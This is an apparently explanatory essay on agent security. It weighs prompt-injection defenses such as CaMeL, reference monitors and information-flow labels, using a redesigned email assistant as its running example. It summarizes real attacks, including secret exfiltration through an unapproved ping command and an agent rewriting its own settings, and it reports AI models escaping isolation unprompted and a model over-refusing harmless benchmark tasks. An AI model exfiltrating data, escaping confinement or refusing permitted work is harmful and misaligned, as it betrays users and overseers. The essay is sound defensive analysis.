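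Because the plan is a program, software can also check all of it before running any of it. CaMeL's own policies look at one tool call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that turns the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every stage the program can reach, and searches every path through it. For a plan that handles invoices, the firm could require

A[¬*confirm* U *search*]

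This means the assistant doesn't confirm the invoice on any path until it has searched for the approval. The STPA analysis identified confirming too early as one of the assistant's unsafe commands, and the software would reject such a plan before sending anything. The extension treats loops cautiously, so it may also reject some safe plans.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

The evidence in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes mainly from eleven attacks on real products. For each attack, the paper identifies which of five classical security principles the product violated. One is complete mediation. The others are:

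- Least privilege: a component has only the permissions its task requires.
- Tamper resistance: attackers can't alter the trusted computing base.
- Secure information flow: sensitive information doesn't reach places the policy forbids.
- Human weak link: the design allows for people who misread a warning or misconfigure a rule.

| Target | What the attack did | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
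| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private emails in a link, which leaked them when the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin (a coding agent), first attack | Put the agent's whole file system online | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, second attack | Sent stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory | Planted instructions that leaked all the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
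| Amp (a coding agent) | Had the agent rewrite its own settings, so that it would run the attacker's code | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the user's browser that stole her login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools | Put control codes in the model's output, which the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation, information flow |
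| ChatGPT Operator (a browser agent) | Copied personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Information flow, human weak link |
| Cursor (a code editor) | Leaked passwords and keys after reading a ticket in a project tracker | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Sent secret keys out through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege, information flow |
| Computer-use agents | Had the agent paste the attacker's command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

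In their earlier paper, Christodorescu and colleagues analyzed the same eleven attacks, which they chose to illustrate the variety of weaknesses that occur in practice. Ten come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the coauthors. The later paper calls the attacks representative, but they weren't drawn as a sample. They show that many kinds of attack have worked, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all attacks the principles would prevent.

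The classification also leaves room for judgment. All eleven products violated secure information flow, partly because the term is broad enough to cover both private data going out and, in several cases, hostile instructions coming in. For the attacks on Cursor and ChatGPT's memory, the paper's written analysis lists more violations than its summary table.

A more serious limitation is that the analysts already knew how each attack worked. With that knowledge, almost anyone could name a rule that would have forbidden it. To find out whether a defense would have stopped the attack, somebody would have to build the defense, check that the product was still useful, and let adaptive attackers try to get around it. The paper didn't do this for any of the eleven.

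Some of the proposed defenses are still convincing without such a test. Amp's agent could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without approval. If the developers had prevented the agent from changing that file, this attack would have failed regardless of what the model output.

The Claude Code case is less clear. Claude Code's developers already required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but had exempted `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name, and the attacker had the agent put a secret key in that name, so the lookup sent the key to the attacker's server. Least privilege would have helped only if the developers had realized that `ping` could send data out, in which case they presumably would not have exempted it.

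For ChatGPT Operator, Christodorescu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent or controlling its information flows, but they say that building such a mechanism for language models is still an open problem. The eleven cases are evidence that these products lacked protections that security engineers have long considered basic, but they are much weaker evidence that adding those protections would have been easy or sufficient.

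### The email assistant, redesigned

The firm can distrust its model without adopting the whole of CaMeL. It can't use Muruaga's rule against reading private data and then sending something outside, because answering a supplier requires both. Instead, it puts a reference monitor between the model and the two tools. The monitor applies five rules:

- The model starts with a fresh input for each incoming message, so one sender's text can't affect the answer to another.
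- If the message came from outside, the search tool returns only mail exchanged with its sender.
- Once the model has read outside mail, it can send only to that sender, and only if the address is on a list of known suppliers that employees maintain. The monitor takes the address from the list, so the model never supplies one.
- Anything else the model wants to send goes to the employee as a draft.
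- The assistant sends no more than five replies a day to any one address.

Once the model has read outside mail, it therefore can't send to new addresses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that such limits needn't make an email assistant much less useful, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what an outsider writes. The monitor also meets Anderson's third requirement, because it is ordinary code that one person could read in full.

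Suppose a stranger emails the employee with hidden instructions telling the model to find her passwords and forward them to him, and the model is fooled. It requests a search for "password". The search tool finds only the stranger's own message, because he and the employee have exchanged no other mail. The model then requests an email to the stranger. His address isn't on the list, so the monitor turns the email into a draft, and the employee finds an odd reply waiting for her approval. This protection doesn't depend on how often such emails fool the model.

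The analyst can now go back through her list of threats:

| Threat | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends the mailbox to a stranger | The monitor prevents it, whatever the model outputs |
| An honest question draws out an internal discussion | The search tool no longer returns internal discussions |
| An outsider poses as a known supplier | The reply goes to the real supplier, unless the thief controls the supplier's account |
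| Someone edits the system prompt file | This can change what the replies say, but not who receives them |
| Two automatic systems answer each other all night | The exchange ends after five replies |
| The assistant wrongly tells a supplier that the firm has approved an invoice | Still possible |
| An urgent message gets no answer | Still possible, and more likely for a new sender, whose reply waits for the employee |
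| Administrators read private mail in the log | No change |

The redesign helps most with threats that depend on where information goes. In the acceptance record, the main remaining risk was that somebody posing as a supplier would get that supplier's prices and bank details. The monitor now sends the reply to the address on the list, so forging the sender's name is no longer enough, and the thief has to take over the supplier's email account. The firm still has to estimate how often this happens, but it can draw on experience with ordinary email fraud, because hijacked accounts were a problem long before language models.

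No rule about addresses can prevent the false confirmation of an invoice, because the right person receives the wrong text. For this one task, the firm could use another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs, the action-selector, in which the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions. The model would choose "report invoice status", and ordinary code would look up the invoice in the accounting system and fill in a standard reply. A malicious email could still make the model choose the wrong action, but it couldn't make the assistant report an approval that the accounting system doesn't contain.

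The monitor and the supplier list also belong in the diagram and need their own checks. An attacker would now gain more by adding his address to the list than by changing what the model does. The attack on Amp worked because the agent could edit the file that was supposed to restrict it. The firm therefore has to make sure that the model can't call any tool that can change the supplier list. This includes tools the firm may add later, such as one that saves new contacts from incoming mail.

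## Where does distrusting the model fall short?

The redesigned email assistant can't send a mailbox to a stranger, but it does less for the employees. It can't look up what colleagues have said about an order, and a new supplier has to wait until somebody approves a draft. An assistant with a broader job would lose more functions.

### Lost usefulness

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its plan without seeing the data. Suppose an employee asks her assistant to deal with Ana's latest question. An ordinary agent would read the message, find that Ana wants a new delivery date, and check the warehouse calendar. A CaMeL agent can check the calendar only if the plan already includes that step.

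This restriction has kept CaMeL from completing many tasks in later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers' own system, which lets the model see results before it chooses the next step, completed 59. The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL, because the researchers had to connect it to the test through an adapter and knew their own system better.

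Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, giving teams of agents 112 tasks about industrial equipment, with and without CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies, so a firm that added them would probably complete even fewer tasks.

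Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from CaMeL and similar defenses at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they consider the usual comparison unfair. It requires the defended agent to finish without help, while the undefended agent may take any action it likes. In practice, many companies make an undefended agent ask a person before it does anything consequential. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the tasks that each agent completes without needing approval. These are their results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model:

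| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels on its data, which asks only when a policy check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text from the planning model | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, their new system | 59.1% |

Prudentia gives the model the labels and policies that apply, so the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It also requires the model to justify opening any hidden text. With a different model, o4-mini, and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

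This argument works only for firms that would otherwise require approval. The original email assistant sent everything without asking, and any restriction is a loss by comparison. But few executives would sign the acceptance record for that assistant, so the realistic alternative to a monitor is probably an employee who approves every email.

Restrictions can even make an agent more useful. Kolluri and colleagues also tested browser agents on simulated websites that contained injections. On the Reddit site, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 25% of its tasks and Prudentia completed 58%, because the injected text often distracted the ordinary agent. These tasks favored Prudentia, since an agent can upvote a post or add a comment without reading what strangers have written.

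Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar benefit for its coding agent. The company put the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and let it work there mostly without interruption. Users then saw 84% fewer requests for permission.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately accept the loss of usefulness. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents are still worth building. An assistant for suppliers' routine questions may be one of them, but narrower agents won't satisfy a company that wants one agent for everything.

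### Policies that nobody can write

The firm could write the assistant's five rules because they concern addresses, senders and numbers of replies. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" would be much harder to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and that formal policy languages can't express them.

Suppose the firm turns the sentence into a rule that blocks any reply containing bank details or another supplier's prices. The rule would block a harmless reply confirming a supplier's own account number. It would also let through "We can't find anyone else who makes this part", which contains no prices or bank details but would ruin the firm's bargaining position.

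The systems researchers' standard for a correct translation is mutual entailment. Let *N* be the policy in natural language and *P* the formal one. The two must agree about every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

*N* permits *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* permits *a* in *s*

The arrow points both ways because the assistant can do harm if *P* permits something that *N* forbids, and is less useful than it should be if *P* forbids something that *N* permits. The rule about bank details is wrong in both ways.

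Nobody can check this condition directly. Software can compute the right-hand side for any action by applying the formal policy, and can sometimes search all the states. The left-hand side has no such procedure, because somebody has to decide what the sentence means in each case, and two careful people may disagree. If a language model decides, its answer is only probably right. As with the model itself, the analyst has no written specification to check against.

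*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to relax the standard, all of them still open research problems:

- Define the terms first. The firm would list what counts as sensitive and which sites count as trusted, then ask whether the two policies agree under those definitions.
- Restrict how people may phrase the sentence and the formal policy, so that the comparison becomes more reliable.
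- Accept some disagreement between the two policies, but put a limit on it and update the translation as the task changes.

Any of these could make the firm more confident in the translation, but someone would still have to judge whether the list of sensitive things matches what the firm cares about.

Ordinary user requests raise the same difficulty. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests by how much the user leaves open. "Pay Ana $450 for invoice 204" specifies everything. "Pay Ana's latest invoice" leaves the amount to be found in a document. "Do what Ana's email asks" leaves even the action open, and attacks succeeded much more often against such requests. A policy writer can derive a tight limit from the first request, but the last gives almost no basis for one.

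If a company has a language model write a policy for each request, the trusted computing base includes model output that may be wrong. Existing systems that translate policies typically use a model to do it and don't validate the result.

How bad this is depends on what the model reads. If the model checks each action while reading a stranger's email, the stranger can attack it. If it instead writes the policy from the employee's request alone, before anyone opens the email, it can still make mistakes, but the stranger can't cause them. Suppose the firm's employees set 2.5 million tasks a year, one policy in a thousand is too loose, and one task in a thousand involves a malicious email. If loose policies and malicious emails are unrelated, they coincide in only two or three tasks a year. They would coincide more often if the model always misread a certain kind of request and an attacker found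 out which.

This protection weakens when the policy has to change during the task, because by then the agent has read untrusted text. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) defends system-level designs that still leave some decisions to models or people, on the grounds that these designs can narrow each decision. A second model is much harder to fool if it only has to pick the subject of the employee's request from a fixed list than if it has to judge whether a reply is safe, which requires reading all the text that an attacker may have written. This is weaker than a formal proof, but the firm knows which decisions the guarantee depends on.

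### Labels that spread

Labels offer a way around some of these rules. The firm could let the assistant read internal mail again and use information-flow control to restrict what leaves. Suppose Ana asks whether the firm has approved her invoice, and the answer is in an email from the accounting department. The software labels each text with whether it is trusted and who may read it:

| Text | Trusted? | Who may read it |
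|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Ana's message | No | The employee and Ana |
| Accounting's email about the invoice | Yes | The employee and accounting |
| The model's reply | No | Only the employee |

The model mixes its inputs, and the software can't determine which of them influenced the reply. It therefore has to assume that all of them did. The reply is untrusted because one input was, and only people who could read every input may read it:

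{employee, Ana} ∩ {employee, accounting} = {employee}

So the assistant can't send Ana the answer, even if the reply is just "yes". If the reply goes into the next model call, its labels go with it. After a few steps, nearly everything is untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it. Researchers call this label explosion.

Removing the labels would bring back the original danger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes defenses assuming the model behaves as badly as possible. It finds that Willison's two-model pattern still leaks information through a corrupted answer if the software doesn't label the data.

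Designers can slow the spread by giving each model call fewer inputs. They can also allow controlled exceptions, such as declassification, which permits the release of specified secret information. For Ana's invoice, ordinary code could read the accounting system and release only "approved" or "not approved". The standard invoice reply in the redesign already works this way. The firm shouldn't declassify the model's whole reply, because a fooled model could put anything from accounting's email into it.

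Endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email with a list of ten things to do. Without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions, but with it she reads the email once and endorses it, and the agent completes the list. Whether someone may release private information depends so much on the situation that they left declassification out of Prudentia, preferring to have the system ask the user about each action.

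One endorsement is less work than ten approvals, but a mistake does more damage. If Ana's email contains an eleventh instruction in invisible text, the employee may endorse that too. The firm could limit the endorsement to one purpose, such as changing delivery dates, and show the employee the exact text that the model will read. A digital signature on the email would show who sent it but not whether it is safe.

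All these exceptions depend on people paying attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 93% doesn't show that the approvals were wrong. But someone who has approved nine harmless drafts in a row is likely to skim the tenth.

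Researchers hope to replace all-or-nothing labels with measurements of how much each input affects the reply. For example, software could remove accounting's email from the input and check whether the reply changes. This might prevent many needless restrictions, but the result would be an estimate, and an attacker could look for cases where it is wrong.

### Harm inside permitted actions

Even perfect labels and policies would not prevent every harm. Suppose Ana sends an amended contract and the employee asks the assistant for a summary. The assistant writes that prices are unchanged, although they rise by 8%. Every check passes because the assistant sent nothing outside the firm and showed the summary only to the employee. Hidden text in the contract may have caused the error, or the model may have misread a table.

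Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can't guarantee safety against invented facts or misunderstood requests. It can replace human approval as a defense against attackers, but not as a way to catch the model's own mistakes.

The attack success rate also matters for payments. Suppose another firm lets its assistant pay known suppliers up to $2,000 per invoice. A thief takes over a supplier's email account, gets the payment details changed, and sends an invoice for $450 with hidden text meant to make the assistant pay $2,000. The monitor would allow that payment because the recipient is on the list and the amount is within the limit. The firm loses an extra $1,550 if the attack works. The monitor limits the size of the loss, but how often it happens depends on the model. If the attack works 20% of the time, the expected extra loss is $310 per such invoice, and at 1% it is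 $15.50.

The firm can sometimes add a rule to catch the error. For example, ordinary code could refuse any payment that doesn't match the amount on the purchase order. That would stop this attack completely, but only for purchases that have an order. Software has no equivalent record to check the contract summary against.

Untrusted data can also determine which of the steps allowed by a plan is carried out. Suppose a CaMeL plan is to pay Ana if her message confirms that the goods have shipped, and otherwise to wait. If she falsely says they have shipped, the assistant pays. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate the guarantee they prove, because the payment was already part of the plan.

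A related failure occurred without any attacker. An agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for different ones. The agent in charge had written its plan in advance, so it continued as if it had received the data it requested. An ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution, so the defense against attackers made this mistake harder to correct.

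The sandbox around Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, let it send data to Anthropic's own service because it can't function otherwise. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic's engineers write that the sandbox worked perfectly and the data still got out. They fixed the flaw by rejecting requests that didn't carry the session's own credentials, and concluded that permitting a destination also permits everything an attacker can do there.

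### Would a robust model be enough?

If the model's reliability matters this much, perhaps a firm should spend its money on a better model instead of a monitor. The case for this has become stronger. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in one of Gray Swan's tests. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' security test, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. A firm that added CaMeL to that model would have given up some usefulness for no measurable gain in security.

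*INFUSE* (2026) provides more direct evidence for this side. Researchers compared two system-level defenses with a model that Meta had trained to resist injections, and only the trained model measurably reduced successful attacks. One of the system-level defenses, Progent, also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured this. However, the researchers had adapted both defenses to an agent that runs commands, and their version of CaMeL, the other defense, kept only its core idea. They say the result doesn't extend to every version of these defenses. The result is still a useful warning to a firm that plans to build its own simplified monitor.

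The main reply is that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed, as Peters-Gill and colleagues warn about GPT-5.5's result of zero successful attacks. Ma and colleagues found that a detector called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. When another model rewrote the attacks, told only whether each attempt had worked, 28% succeeded. Of the five defenses compared, only Progent still held up.

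Robustness to injected text also doesn't help when the instructions come from the user. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic explains that its model-level defenses depend on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction himself. A limit on network access would have stopped the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

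A cautious model can also refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 often did so in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, possibly because it detected that it was in a benchmark full of injections. A comparison between robust models and monitors should therefore count the harmless tasks that go undone with each approach.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defenses inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks. It objects to relying on them alone, because the same model would then interpret the instructions and decide whether it may carry them out. A separate monitor doesn't fail just because the model does. Anthropic, which has an incentive to praise its models, also says the model-level defenses in its own products are strong but can't stand alone.

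The value of an independent check depends on what the agent can access. If a firm's chatbot can only answer questions about opening hours, the firm could reasonably rely on a robust model alone, because the chatbot's worst failure is an embarrassing reply. If an assistant can access a whole mailbox, even an attack that very rarely succeeds could cause a large loss.

### Could a capable model get out?

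Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model will get around whatever confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had directed them to do this.

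The systems researchers read this as a failure of complete mediation, because the controls covered direct connections but not every indirect one. On this reading, OpenAI's confinement was incomplete, so the incident doesn't show that confinement can't work.

They are probably right about this incident, but the same argument could be made after any escape. Investigators can always identify the path that nobody checked and conclude that mediation was incomplete, so no incident could count against the principle. A firm needs to know how often competent builders manage to check every path, and the record so far is not encouraging. In Anthropic's products, widely used isolation software held up well, and the part that failed was a network filter the company had built itself.

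Even CaMeL had a security gap when Peters-Gill and colleagues combined three agents, each running it. One agent read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and one coordinated the other two. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as data but copied a summary of them into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

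This did not require an unusually capable model. Each agent followed its rules, but no rule covered the text that passed between them. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in every such team with at least one source of untrusted data. They fixed it by sending instructions and data separately, after which no attack in their security test succeeded. In the industrial test, the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

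Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent more incidents like OpenAI's. OpenAI's response combines stricter isolation with more alignment training and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. This seems sensible for agents that write and run code, because they can try a huge number of actions and often need large shared services.

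The email assistant is much easier to confine. Its model can request only a search or a message and can't run code. A more capable model would write more persuasive emails, but it would have no more tools. The firm still has to assume that the model might attack the monitor, for example with a malformed request that makes it crash. If the monitor crashes, no messages should go out until someone has restarted it.

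### What the firm still has to estimate

Anthropic reports that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. With a monitor to limit the damage, the firm no longer depends on a single attack success rate. It needs several estimates instead:

| What to estimate | How the firm could find out |
|---|---|
| How often a malicious email fools the model | Adaptive attacks on a copy of the assistant |
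| How often the model is wrong without an attack | Employees check a random sample of replies and summaries |
| How often employees approve a bad draft | The security team adds harmless test drafts with obvious faults |
| How likely the monitor is to have a gap | Reviewers read its code, and testers try to get past it |
| How many tasks the restrictions prevent | The firm runs the same tasks with and without them |

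Suppose the firm still expects the 7.6 successful campaigns a year from its earlier estimate, where "successful" now means only that the model obeys the attacker. If the worst that the monitor permits costs $2,000 per campaign, the firm loses at most about $15,000 in a normal year. If the monitor has a gap that every attacker can use, each campaign costs $50,000 again and the year costs $380,000. With a 1% chance of such a gap, the expected cost is

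0.99 × $15,200 + 0.01 × $380,000 ≈ $19,000

With a 10% chance, it is about $52,000. A more robust model would help in either case, because halving the number of successful campaigns would halve both figures.

The 1% is the hardest number to justify. Sending the assistant more malicious emails is a poor way to measure it, because most fail to fool the model and so never test the monitor. Testers can learn more by taking the model's place, as Muruaga's software did, and sending the monitor any request they like. The firm can repair any gap they find. If they find none, the firm still can't say that the chance is 1%, but it has tested the monitor against a person deliberately trying to get past it, which is a harder test than a fooled model.
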